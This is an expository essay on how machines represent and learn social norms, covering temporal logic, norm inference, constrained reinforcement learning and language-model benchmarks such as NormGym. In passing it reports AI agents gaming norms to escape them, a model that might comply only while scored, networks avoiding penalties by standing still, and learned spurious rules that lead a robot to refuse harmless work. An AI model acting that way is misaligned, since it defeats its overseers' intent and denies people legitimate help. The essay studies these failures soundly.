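"Don't wake anyone" is easy to add to the home's rules because it is a sentence. A machine needs a version with an exact meaning, and since many norms concern the order of events, researchers often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL). The computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 as a way to reason about programs. An LTL formula starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is blocking the fire door". It combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), and adds four operators for time:

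- X p: p is true at the next step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then.

In linear temporal logic (LTL), "never block the fire door" becomes G ¬blocked, and "if you borrow the wheelchair, bring it back some day" becomes G(borrowed → F returned), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". The bare compliance reward couldn't represent the wheelchair norm, which has no deadline, but LTL can, because each formula is true or false of an entire infinite sequence of steps. No finite record can prove that the borrower broke the norm, since they could still return the wheelchair later, so the manager would do better to set a deadline.

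Kasenberg and colleagues write the consent norm like this:

$$\begin{aligned} G\big(&(\text{consentGiven} \to ((X\,\text{careGiven})\;U\;\text{consentWithdrawn}))\\ \land\;&(\text{consentWithdrawn} \to ((\neg X\,\text{careGiven})\;U\;\text{consentGiven}))\big) \end{aligned}$$

The proposition "careGiven" records whether the robot gave care on the previous step, so "X careGiven" means it is giving care now. The formula means roughly that, at all times, if the person gives consent, the robot must give care until they withdraw consent, and if they withdraw consent, the robot must not give care until they consent again.

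A nurse could check that sentence, but she would probably miss two differences between the formula and the norm. The formula requires nothing before the first signal, so it allows the robot to wash someone who hasn't said anything yet. And because "until" requires the second event to happen, the formula is false if a resident consents and never changes her mind, however well the robot behaves. Neither problem matters much in the consent experiment, where signals arrive every few steps and never stop. A weaker "until" and a clause for the time before the first signal would easily fix both.

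### Inferring a formula from conduct

A person has to write the formula unless a machine can infer it. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) propose a method that takes the same input as inverse reinforcement learning but returns LTL formulas. Kasenberg and colleagues later call this norm inference.

For each candidate formula, software builds an automaton that runs alongside the environment, as in the product described earlier. The method then has to measure how badly a sequence breaks the formula. A yes/no answer would be too coarse, because it would treat a robot that blocked the fire door twice in the same way as one that never moved away from it. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead count the fewest steps that one would have to skip for the rest of the sequence to comply, with later steps counting for less:

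$$\text{Viol}_{\varphi}(\tau) = \min_{N:\;\tau \setminus N \,\models\, \varphi}\;\sum_{t \in N} \gamma^{t}$$

Here φ is the formula, τ is the sequence, N is a set of skipped steps, and τ∖N ⊨ φ means that the remaining steps satisfy the formula. If γ is 0.9, the penalty for blocking the door at steps 2 and 5 is 0.81 + 0.59 = 1.40, and the penalty for blocking it forever is 10.

This cost measures time rather than harm. A robot that borrows the wheelchair at step 2 and never returns it has a violation cost of only 0.81, because skipping that single step makes the rest of its behavior comply. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes longer violations are worse.

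Kasenberg and Scheutz extend the cost from a sequence to a policy by giving the agent an extra choice at each step. The agent can let the automaton read the step, or suspend the automaton and incur a penalty of 1. The violation cost of a policy is the expected discounted sum of these penalties, provided that the automaton accepts the sequence. The logical method therefore also adds up numbers step by step, over pairs of an environment state and an automaton state. But the numbers come from the formula, which a person can still read.

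A low cost isn't enough to make a formula a good explanation, because "the robot gives care or it doesn't" costs nothing for any behaviour. The method therefore subtracts the violation cost of a policy that acts at random:

$$\text{Obj}(\varphi) = \text{Viol}_{\varphi}(\pi_{\text{observed}}) - \text{Viol}_{\varphi}(\pi_{\text{random}})$$

A lower score is better. In the consent world, the rule "never give care" gives a penalty of about 5 to both a compliant robot, which gives care roughly half the time, and a random one, so its score is near 0. The consent formula penalizes only the random robot, so its score is negative.

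I think this comparison works poorly for norms that are hard to break by accident. Stealing a purse takes a series of purposeful moves, which a robot acting at random would almost never make. So even if everybody obeys a norm against theft, the norm scores close to 0, hardly better than a formula that is always true.

Finally, Kasenberg and Scheutz run the search with genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas, alters and recombines them, and retains the better ones. The search favors lower scores and also fewer symbols, because a long enough formula could simply list everything that happened. It returns each formula for which it found no alternative that was better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

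Kasenberg and colleagues also tested the method on demonstrators that had no norm. In each of 50 trials, an agent moved around a grid of 16 cells, each with a random reward. Its moves went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. The learner inferred norms from 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A planner given only those norms then acted in the same grid, and in many cases the planner earned about as much reward as the demonstrator.

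This is less surprising than it sounds, because the best policy on a small grid is probably to go to a high-reward cell and stay near it, and "eventually stay here" is a very short formula. The result shows that rules can imitate some reward-driven behaviour, but also that the method can find "norms" where there are none. Kasenberg and colleagues defend this by appealing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats something as having beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well. But a care robot would use the norm for more than prediction, and if it watched a resident sit in the same armchair every day, it might conclude that she was obliged to sit there.

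Kasenberg and colleagues don't report testing whether norm inference can recover the consent norm, on which inverse reinforcement learning had failed. They say it could in principle, but would take a long time because the formula is complex. The formula has 15 symbols, not counting brackets, and by my count the three propositions and the usual operators allow more than 20 trillion formulas of that length, though many are equivalent. The experiment therefore compared a reward learned from demonstrations with a formula that the demonstrator had from the start. They mention a faster search method, but it only works for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. More recent work on the problem includes *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), in which the learner can ask questions.

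### Learning norms by assuming that people share them

Norm inference explains the behavior of whoever the machine has observed, so it can return one person's habit as easily as a group's standard. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) model norms as shared by a group. A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several agents, each with its own reward. They add norms to the game, each a function v that takes any agent's history and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. Every agent assumes that all the others nearly always comply with the same set of norms, but it doesn't know which norms are in the set.

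The norms take two forms. A prohibition bars a type of action when it would have a particular result, such as moving onto a cell with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent polluted must clean it within 20 steps. The deadline avoids the problem with the wheelchair.

Agent i then plans with an augmented reward, which one can write as

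$$R'_i = R_i(s,a_i,s') - \sum_{v} P_i(v \mid h)\,C_i(v)\,v(h)$$

Here P is the probability that agent i gives to the group having norm v after history h, and C is how much agent i minds breaking it. If an apple is worth 1, C is 5, and the agent thinks it 60 per cent likely that a norm forbids taking the apple, then taking it is worth 1 − 0.6 × 5 = −2. The agent takes the apple only if that probability is below 20 per cent. (In the experiments, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simplify this. Their agents either obey every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold, or draw a set of norms according to their probabilities and obey those for ten steps.)

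The agent learns by calculating how likely each observed action would be if a given norm were in force. Suppose agents would walk around a foreign apple 90 per cent of the time under the norm and 30 per cent of the time without it. A learner that initially assigns the norm a 5 per cent probability would assign it 97 per cent after observing six detours. The result is the same whether one agent makes all six or six agents make one each, because the learner assumes that they share the norm.

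Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated world with apple fields, a river and three roles. Three experienced agents followed five norms, and a newcomer had to identify these among 68 candidates by watching the agents. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error needed millions. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so even after 300 steps the newcomer was on average only 40 per cent sure that the duty existed.

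The newcomer also learned many norms that nobody was following. By the end it had accepted 83 per cent of the five real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real, which means roughly four real norms and nine false ones. Some of the false ones were near-copies of real norms with a different pollution threshold, which does little harm. Others arose by accident. For example, the river never became more than 55 per cent polluted, because the cleaner kept cleaning it, and the newcomer concluded that moving around when pollution was above that level was forbidden. A care robot with this fault might refuse to work during a power cut because it had never seen anyone work in the dark.

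In another experiment, newcomers who did not know the norms replaced older agents as they died. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear, sometimes even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to only one role, so newcomers had few agents to learn it from. Agents that resampled their norms every ten steps also often abandoned a duty halfway through. When three agents started with no norms, they still came to agree on some, many of them useless. The agents in these experiments complied because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had built in a large loss of reward for violations, not because other agents punished them.

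This rule-based model gives each agent an individual reward function that includes the norms, which supports the view that rewards can represent norms in the behavioural sense. But the reward is only what the agent computes at the end, and keeping only the reward would lose two useful features of the model. The function v applies to anyone's history, so a robot can use it to judge a visitor as well as itself. C and P are also separate, as Bicchieri's account seemed to require for a robot that moves to another home.

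The learner also has to know people's rewards to find the norms, because it detects a norm when people act against their apparent interests. For example, a resident leaving the last apple is evidence of a norm only if she likes apples.

Choosing the weights is still difficult too. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that high enough violation costs guarantee that a set of norms is stable once agents believe in it strongly enough, but the designer still has to choose those costs, as with the penalty for pushing in.

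### Keeping the norm out of the task reward

Some recent systems avoid this by keeping the norms separate from the task reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home robot that earns reward for quickly reminding someone to take her medicine, helping her shower and making her breakfast. Norms limit how it may do this. Breakfast usually comes after the shower, medicine comes after breakfast except on fasting days, and the robot may let her linger over her coffee. The robot should find the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the norms.

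They write the norms in a logic that can mention probabilities. A typical formula is

$$P_{\ge 0.85}(\neg\text{hazard}\;U\;\text{goal})$$

which requires the agent to have at least an 85 per cent chance of reaching the goal without first entering a hazard. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. It then goes through the states one at a time and changes the action if this raises the reward and keeps the required probability high enough. When no single change helps, it stops.

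Makarova and Abbas prove that the resulting policy satisfies the formula and that no single permitted change improves it, but it may still be far from the best policy. In a test world with four states, the algorithm found the best policy without random changes. In one with six states, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03 when the best permitted one was worth 78.71. Occasional random changes can help it move past such policies, but with the hazard formula above, even the best setting found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. The test worlds are tiny, and their formulas are about reaching places, not medicine or coffee. The algorithm doesn't handle conflicts between norms.

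Their paper also gives a reason to doubt that norms reduce to rewards. In the logic they use, what an agent ought to do is whatever holds when it acts optimally. So in theory there is a second, hidden reward behind the norm, and complying means maximising it. They never construct this reward. If no reward for single steps can represent the norm, which they suspect is the case for some of their formulas, the value has to attach to whole histories. The natural way to specify which histories get which value is a logical formula, so one has to write down the norm to define the reward it was supposed to follow from. I find this persuasive as a point about explanation, though one could still use the resulting reward to control a robot.

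Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, focuses on exceptions to norms. His system has a learner and an adviser, which contains a model of each stakeholder's arguments. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company would argue that taxis may stop unless they are off duty. The police would argue that even a working taxi may not stop if there is a parking space nearby or the road is a fast one. To decide whether the norm applies, the adviser accepts the arguments that no other argument attacks, rejects those that the accepted ones attack, and repeats this with the arguments that remain. When two arguments attack each other, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie.

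If the norm applies and the learner has broken it, the adviser sends a signal of −1, which the learner keeps separate from its reward. Following earlier work by Neufeld, the learner estimates future violations and gives avoiding them priority over reward, much as the strict-priority algorithm in the previous section does. Alcaraz rejects simple penalties because a large enough reward would outweigh them. He also rejects cancelling the reward after a violation, because that would benefit an agent whose reward was negative, and a second violation would have no further effect once the reward was zero.

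Alcaraz tests the system on a simulated taxi and adds an algorithm that learns exceptions to a norm from records of past decisions. The algorithm must be given the norm beforehand. He also describes a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms instead of complying with them. The snack robot did this when it looked for a nurse to send it on an errand so that the queue rule would no longer apply.

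He remarks that an operator can switch norms on and off after training, provided that the learner has practised with the switches. But the operator can't add a new norm, because the learner has never trained with it. This limits the main attraction of written rules. The manager may need only a minute to write "don't wake anyone", but a robot of this kind would need more training before it could follow the rule.

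A planner that looks up the rules each time it acts doesn't have this problem. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, start with a woman called Karli who tells her assistant not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says that it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The system stores each instruction as a rule with a context, a type of behaviour and a verdict. Before it carries out a plan, it checks whether the plan is permissible. For sensitive matters, it treats anything Karli hasn't permitted as forbidden. When her instructions conflict, it applies the following rules:

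- A later permission makes an exception to an earlier prohibition that covers more.
- A later prohibition cancels an earlier permission if it covers everything the permission does.
- A prohibition that covers only part of a permission removes that part, whichever came first.

Olson and colleagues prove that these rules never class the same act as both permissible and impermissible. They also built a chatbot that uses the rules and tested it on 1,536 artificial dialogues. Its answers all matched the labels they had assigned themselves, but at least one label is debatable. In that dialogue, Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids the bot to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, and then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks, the labelled answer is "I can't say." Many people would take Plato's last sentence as an exception to the one before. The perfect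 score is good evidence that the software follows its rules, but weaker evidence that the rules match what people mean.

If a home gives a robot permission to park in the lounge and later bans all equipment from the lounge, the two rules conflict. The legal maxim that later rules override earlier ones would cancel the robot's permission, but the maxim that specific rules override general ones would preserve it. Written rules make the conflict visible, but someone still has to choose a maxim.

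The chatbot has no reward to trade against a norm. This makes it safe in one respect, but it also means that a rule like "You must share my health conditions with my children" only allows the chatbot to share them and gives it no reason to do so. The chatbot also considers one person's wishes at a time, whereas a social norm belongs to a group.

### What written rules leave open

All these systems need someone to supply the propositions. Kasenberg and colleagues admit this but fairly reply that inverse reinforcement learning usually needs hand-picked features too. Moving from rewards to logic therefore doesn't solve the problem of what to record. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer chose from 68 candidate norms, including the five real ones, that the researchers had generated from their own list of terms. The newcomer could not have learned a norm outside that set, such as one against whistling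 near the cleaner.

Vague terms are harder still. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, give the example of "harm" in Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, whose meaning varies so much between settings that no one has defined it for a general-purpose robot. Ordinary norms are full of such terms. For example, staff at the care home should knock and give a resident a reasonable time to answer before opening the door. An engineer could write "30 seconds", but that is too short for a resident who uses a walking frame and too long for one who has just cried out. The engineer could instead make "a reasonable time has passed" a proposition and train a neural network to decide when it is true. The rule would stay readable, but the difficult part of the norm would be inside the network, where nobody can read it.

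LTL is particularly weak at representing permissions. A formula describes which sequences of events are acceptable, and "the robot may park in the lounge" rules out none of them, since the robot complies whether it parks there or not. Engineers can write a permission as an exception to a prohibition, as Alcaraz does, but this method can't record a permission that has no prohibition to qualify. Guido Governatori, who works on computer models of law, argued in 2015 that temporal logic may be unsuitable for real-life norms, because of a puzzle about permissions, obligations and duties that arise after a violation. In a similar case, staff may not open a resident's letters unless she asks them to, but anyone who does can put it right by apologising at once. Staff may also read a letter aloud if they were permitted to open it. A formula that treats her request and their apology as equally acceptable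 doesn't record which letters staff were permitted to open, so an apology could seem to give them the right to read the letter aloud. A reward of zero in both cases loses the same distinction.

Conflicts between norms also bring back the weights that rules were meant to avoid. In the simplest version of Alcaraz's system, all norms are equally important and the learner minimises the number of violations. If two bells ring while a robot is bathing a frail resident, leaving her alone is one violation and ignoring the bells is two, so the robot leaves her. Alcaraz suggests ranking or weighting the norms, and notes that with weights, many small violations can count for more than one large one. A set of weights is again a reward function, although a short and readable one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents handle obligations in the order they arise, so they would respond to a request for tea before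 a fall that happened a minute later. Tennant and colleagues add that members of a society often disagree about which rule should have priority. Without any priority, a robot may do nothing, like the one in Asimov's stories that is stuck between two laws while its human colleagues are in danger. Tennant and colleagues report that experimenters have seen similar deadlocks in real "ethical" robots.

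Rules therefore work best as representations in the structural sense. Someone can read off who may do what and with what exceptions, apply the same rule to a visitor, and find the line that needs changing. In the behavioural sense, rules have little advantage over a reward that has the same memory, and most of the systems here turn their rules into numbers before they act. As learnable representations, rules work well when the right terms are already on the list and badly when they aren't. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest shortening the list by leaving the norm in ordinary language and having a large language model judge whether someone's conduct complies with it.

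## Norms learned as patterns by language models

A large language model can often judge without a formula whether a nurse gave a resident "a reasonable time to answer", because it has learned from a huge amount of text how people use such words. Developers then train it further with rewards, but this doesn't necessarily mean that any norms it follows are stored inside it as a reward function.

### Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

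A reward can be a signal that shapes a system during training or a quantity that the trained system represents and maximises. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of system in a simulated world where a newcomer must work out a community's hidden norm.

One was a small language model. For each situation it produced four answers, and software gave each answer a reward r. The training then used each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the other three:

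$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose two of four answers are right and earn 1, and the other two are wrong and earn 0. Each right answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each wrong one has −2/3. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that situation. The method changes how likely the model is to give certain answers but doesn't train it to estimate rewards. After training, the developers can delete the scoring software.

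The other system was a deep Q-network (DQN). For each of five actions, it estimates the discounted sum of rewards that will follow, and it takes the physically possible action with the highest estimate. If it has learned that nobody may leave by the left door, its estimate for stepping through that door is low. This trained system does contain something like the reward, and maximises it.

Developers can therefore use rewards to teach a model a norm without the model storing the norm as a reward. A language model might still learn to predict what its scorers like and produce it, since nothing in the first method prevents this. The difference is like that between the shopper who accepts the norm against stealing and the one who fears the guard. A robot that has simply learned to knock will keep knocking, while one that maximises its expected score may stop when it can tell that nobody is scoring.

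### From prose to scores

Developers write many of the norms for their models in ordinary prose. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. Both contain some firm prohibitions and many defaults that depend on context. The Model Spec ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, companies that build products on the model, or users, and it specifies which defaults those companies and users may change. Anthropic's constitution relies more on explaining its reasons and leaves the model to judge much of how to apply them. In form, both documents are much closer to the care home's rules than to a table of rewards.

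Training, however, requires numerical scores. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers can provide them, as in RLHF. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, a language model makes many of these comparisons by judging which of two answers better fits a written principle. A language model can also score an answer using a rubric, which lists criteria and the points for each.

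Suppose a care home scores its robot with a rubric that gives 4 points for knocking on a resident's door, 3 for waiting and 3 for a polite greeting. If a resident falls, a robot that knocks, waits and greets her scores 10, while one that hears the fall and goes straight in scores at most 3. An engineer can add an exception for emergencies, but has to think of it first. The total also doesn't show which criterion the robot failed. A score of 7 could mean that it knocked but didn't wait, or that it didn't greet the resident, and only the first breaks the norm.

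A grader that reads the whole document can do better because it can account for the fall even if no criterion mentions it. But the training signal is still only a number. The reasons for that number are in the document and the grader's reading of it, and the model has to infer them from many scored examples.

### People as pattern completers

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that people don't need a built-in reward to follow norms either. They revise the 2024 theory that distinguished explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, which they can't. They model a person as an actor with something like a language model in the brain, who decides by completing a pattern.

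When Alice has to act at time t, she starts from an observation o and adds pieces of text z, such as memories or answers to questions she asks herself, until she arrives at an action a:

$$o_t \;\to\; z_t^{(1)} \;\to\; \dots \;\to\; z_t^{(K)} \;\to\; a_t$$

Each new piece depends on everything before it. Some pieces come from her memory, and the rest from a network that predicts how the text continues.

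In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar effect, but it would apply in many more situations. She doesn't need a memory that she shouldn't eat the plate, because that knowledge is in the network's weights. Repetition can also move a norm from memory into the weights. The norm then works faster and is harder to argue away, so even good arguments change it slowly.

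The questions Alice asks herself can vary, but Leibo and colleagues think that people mostly ask three: what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" For the nurse at the snack queue, the answer to the last question changes when her shift ends, even if no engineer has defined a variable for being on duty. But this requires the text to mention that her shift has ended. The model retrieves from memory whatever is most similar to the current query, which may not be what matters most, so the text can omit the end of her shift just as an engineer can omit a variable.

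Sanctions also work through the text. A sanction is information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more likely. It needn't harm its target. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister never hears it, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. Likewise, a new resident can learn the queue rule by overhearing a complaint about a visitor. If she could learn only from rewards for her own actions, she would learn nothing from that complaint.

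Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative when people who are mostly strangers share a conventional pattern of sanctioning that encourages it or discourages the alternative. A convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. If someone's memories of drivers keeping left were replaced with memories of drivers keeping right, that person would be more likely to keep right. This definition of a convention requires no payoffs, so it applies even though both sides of the road are equally good.

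Leibo and colleagues treat maximising as another learned norm. People learn to list the options, predict the consequences and choose the option with the highest expected value, and some communities enforce this procedure. Journals reject an economist's paper if it violates the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who skips the cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble at work. The same network can follow this procedure when the context calls for it. If a text says the goal is to maximise quarterly profits, a network trained on business writing will continue it with profitable strategies, and the goal is then a sentence in the context. Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives affect people, but they claim that pattern completion can also explain those effects.

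### Is a good predictor a maximiser?

A defender of rewards can reply that a predictor is just a maximiser under another name. This is true in a precise sense. Let p(a | c) be the probability that Alice does a in context c, and let her utility for a be log p(a | c). Among all policies π, the one that maximises expected utility plus a bonus for varied behaviour is p itself:

$$p(\cdot \mid c) = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a \mid c) \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

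The expression is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π and p are the same. If Alice eats the apple with probability 0.8 and the banana with probability 0.2, the utilities are −0.22 and −1.61. When Bob asks her to save the apple, the probabilities change and the utilities have to be recalculated. The method works for any predictor, however bad, so it is trivial in the same way as the redescribed menus discussed earlier.

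Leibo and colleagues accept that an observer can model a master craftsman as if he were solving an optimisation problem, but they argue that this doesn't tell us how he decides, and that he is more likely doing what a master does. They cite a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, whose bows provide most of their meat. The experts didn't know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This is good evidence that the bow makers don't work out each design from an accurate model of physics. It is weaker evidence against reward-based explanations in general, because someone who learned from praise and successful hunts which designs to repeat might not know the trade-offs either.

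They also argue that their theory is simpler because it needs only pattern completion, whereas reward theories need a mechanism for maximising and a utility function supplied by the researcher. Small changes in the supplied numbers can matter a great deal, as they did in the simulations of silly rules. But the pattern-completion network also comes from outside the theory, already trained on a culture's texts. If a researcher can explain any custom by saying that the network must have learned it, the theory is as hard to refute as a reward theory whose utility function can be made to fit any behaviour.

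They object that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, so it can't explain someone who used to prefer rock music and now prefers electronic music. A reward that depends on what the person has heard so far could represent the change, just as a reward with memory could represent consent. The difficulty is again learning such a reward, here from a few years of listening. The objection is therefore about what an algorithm can infer, not what a reward can express.

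The two accounts predict different results when a researcher changes precedents but leaves payoffs alone, or the reverse. Leibo and colleagues don't report such an experiment. They conjecture that groups of pattern completers will keep their norms and that newcomers will adopt those norms by observing sanctions. NormGym offers a test of the second conjecture for language models, but not for people.

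### Learning a hidden norm in 200 steps

NormGym is a set of ten small grid worlds, including a café, a bank and a library. A newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. It shares the room with other simulated agents, who nearly all follow a norm that nobody has told it. Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms, so that a model couldn't simply recall them from its training:

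- Twelve concern access, such as never leaving by the bottom door.
- Eleven concern procedure, such as never moving on a turn divisible by three.
- Sixteen concern coordination, such as queueing in a zigzag.
- Eleven concern allocation, such as leaving by the door assigned to the colour of one's shirt.

When any agent breaks the norm, a red X marks it for one step. At least one other agent doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer has violations to observe. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, and updates a written statement of the norm during them. It must then act on its final statement in new episodes, some in the same café and some in a room it hasn't seen. In each test, the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success requires reaching both goals without any violations.

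| | Joint success, same room | Joint success, new room | Goals reached, same room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Better of two DQNs | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had more difficulty finding out the norm than following it. About four people attempted each of 25 norms, and the human score of 88 per cent counts only the best result on each, so it shows only that the tasks are solvable.

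These results don't show that a norm can't be a reward function, because NormGym's own environment includes the norm in the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 20\,\omega$$

ω is 1 if the newcomer breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. Each goal is worth 10, and one violation cancels the reward for both. The penalty also exceeds anything the newcomer could save by taking a shorter route. A planner that knows the norm succeeds every time. The reward therefore represents all 50 norms in the behavioural sense by construction, and NormGym tests whether a newcomer can infer them.

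The DQNs show that a network can be trained on the right reward and still fail to learn the behaviour it is meant to produce. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each norm on this reward for a million steps, 5,000 times as long as the language models had. Without the penalties for violations and collisions, the simpler of two designs reached every goal in the familiar café, but its joint success was 6.7 per cent. With the penalties, it reached only 10.7 per cent of its goals, and joint success rose to 8 per cent. Both designs waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing but wait. The networks had mostly learned to avoid penalties by standing still.

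The language models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Their statements of the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it had to keep its distance from agents in other groups. It watched others come too close 173 times without a penalty, and gave up the belief only when it got a red X for its own next move. Most human participants reported learning from others, or from both others and their own mistakes.

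This fits poorly with the conjecture that newcomers will adopt norms by watching sanctions. The models adopt some norms, but they learn much less from other people's sanctions than the theory suggests. Leibo and colleagues use language models as stand-ins for culturally competent adults, so a simulation built that way may underestimate how quickly people learn the customs of a new place.

The models also picked up rules that didn't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43 per cent of the separate rules were spurious, such as bans on entering certain areas. The model could still succeed, because an extra restriction often does no harm in a short test. In a care home, a robot that followed the queue correctly but also refused to walk past the window would be less useful, and it would give several false rules to anyone who asked for the house rules.

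### What the scores left out

Li and colleagues also tried to train the small language model described above to learn norms. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. One version earned a reward for choosing a good action that complied with the norm. It also earned a small bonus for answering in the right format with any statement of the norm, but the content of its reasoning and statement didn't affect the score. Another version judged whether someone else's move broke the norm, a third picked the norm from a list, and a fourth combined the first two tasks.

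| Trained to | Accuracy on its own task, before → after | Joint success in the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a compliant action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge others' moves | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Act and judge | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The scores rose a lot, but the ability the researchers wanted barely improved. A good action earns the same reward whether the model understood the norm or guessed a safe move. Even the version that learned to judge other agents from their past behaviour and sanctions hardly used this evidence to revise its beliefs in the full test.

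The gain from combining the tasks may be smaller than it looks. The full test had only 51 episodes, so the 13.7 per cent success rate represents seven successes, compared with two for the version that picked norms from a list. Unlike the rest, the version that only judged others had not first practised playing the game, which could explain why it failed to act well. Results from a model with four billion parameters also may not hold for a much larger one.

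### Copying habits along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues tested a similar ability in conversation. Two agents who share a hidden norm, such as including a smiley or writing "drendal" instead of "and", debate difficult multiple-choice questions with a newcomer. When the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the other two reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and mostly takes part later.

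A newcomer that only kept a record of its last ten debates largely failed to follow the norms, even when a frontier model powered it. Adding a norm module, a separate step in which a language model edits each message to fit the community, greatly improved compliance. The most successful module showed the model some transcripts and asked for a message consistent with their patterns, without stating the norm. Its messages complied about 61 per cent of the time, averaged over norms and models. Modules that first wrote down the norm and then applied it could make mistakes at either step.

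Wynn and colleagues conclude that learning norms requires this kind of architecture. But the newcomer without a module was told to keep the discussion going and was not told about a norm or asked to match the others' style. Part of the gain may therefore come from telling the model what to look for.

Success also depended on how familiar the pattern was. With one model, the best module began messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when that was the norm, but followed the equally simple norm of beginning with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time. Norms that required a word an exact number of times were especially hard. The models seem to have learned patterns that were easy for them to produce, which were not necessarily the ones the group enforced.

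Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a star. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more of these habits it also copied. They next made the habits harmful to copy. One agent, for example, opened every answer with a fourteen-line sonnet, although the newcomer had a limit of 200 words. The models' answers and their compliance both got much worse, each falling by more than half with the strongest model in the modules. Children also copy pointless actions, but in experiments they did so less when copying had a downside.

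The instruction to match the patterns in the transcripts explains some of this copying, since a star is part of the pattern. It can't explain all of it, because another module also copied, though less, when it was given examples of accepted and rejected messages and told to find the simplest rule that separated them.

NormGym seems to point the other way. Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, and GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of eight norms. There are several likely reasons for the difference:

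- They used only norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved perfectly, so it had the least trouble with these to begin with.
- A red X shows who broke the norm and when, while "No response." could be a reaction to anything in a message.
- GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than most of those in the debates.
- Joint success counts only violations and missed goals. A newcomer that copied a harmless pause could still get a perfect score, whereas Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit.

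For the procedure norms, the irrelevant habit was that everyone else left by the same door. The newcomer's task already told it which door to use, so it would have failed the task by copying the others. GPT-5.6 Sol did absorb the habit on one of the two norms where its performance fell. The real norm forbade the bottom door, but the model inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the others' pauses. NormGym's result is therefore compatible with a fair amount of copying, though it suggests that clear sanctions and a stronger model help.

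### Individuals, aggregates and groups

Wynn and colleagues object that current training methods align models to individuals or aggregates, and not to groups. This criticism is fair for a reward model trained on separate people's preferences, because averaging what each person wants leaves out what they expect of each other, as in the landlord example.

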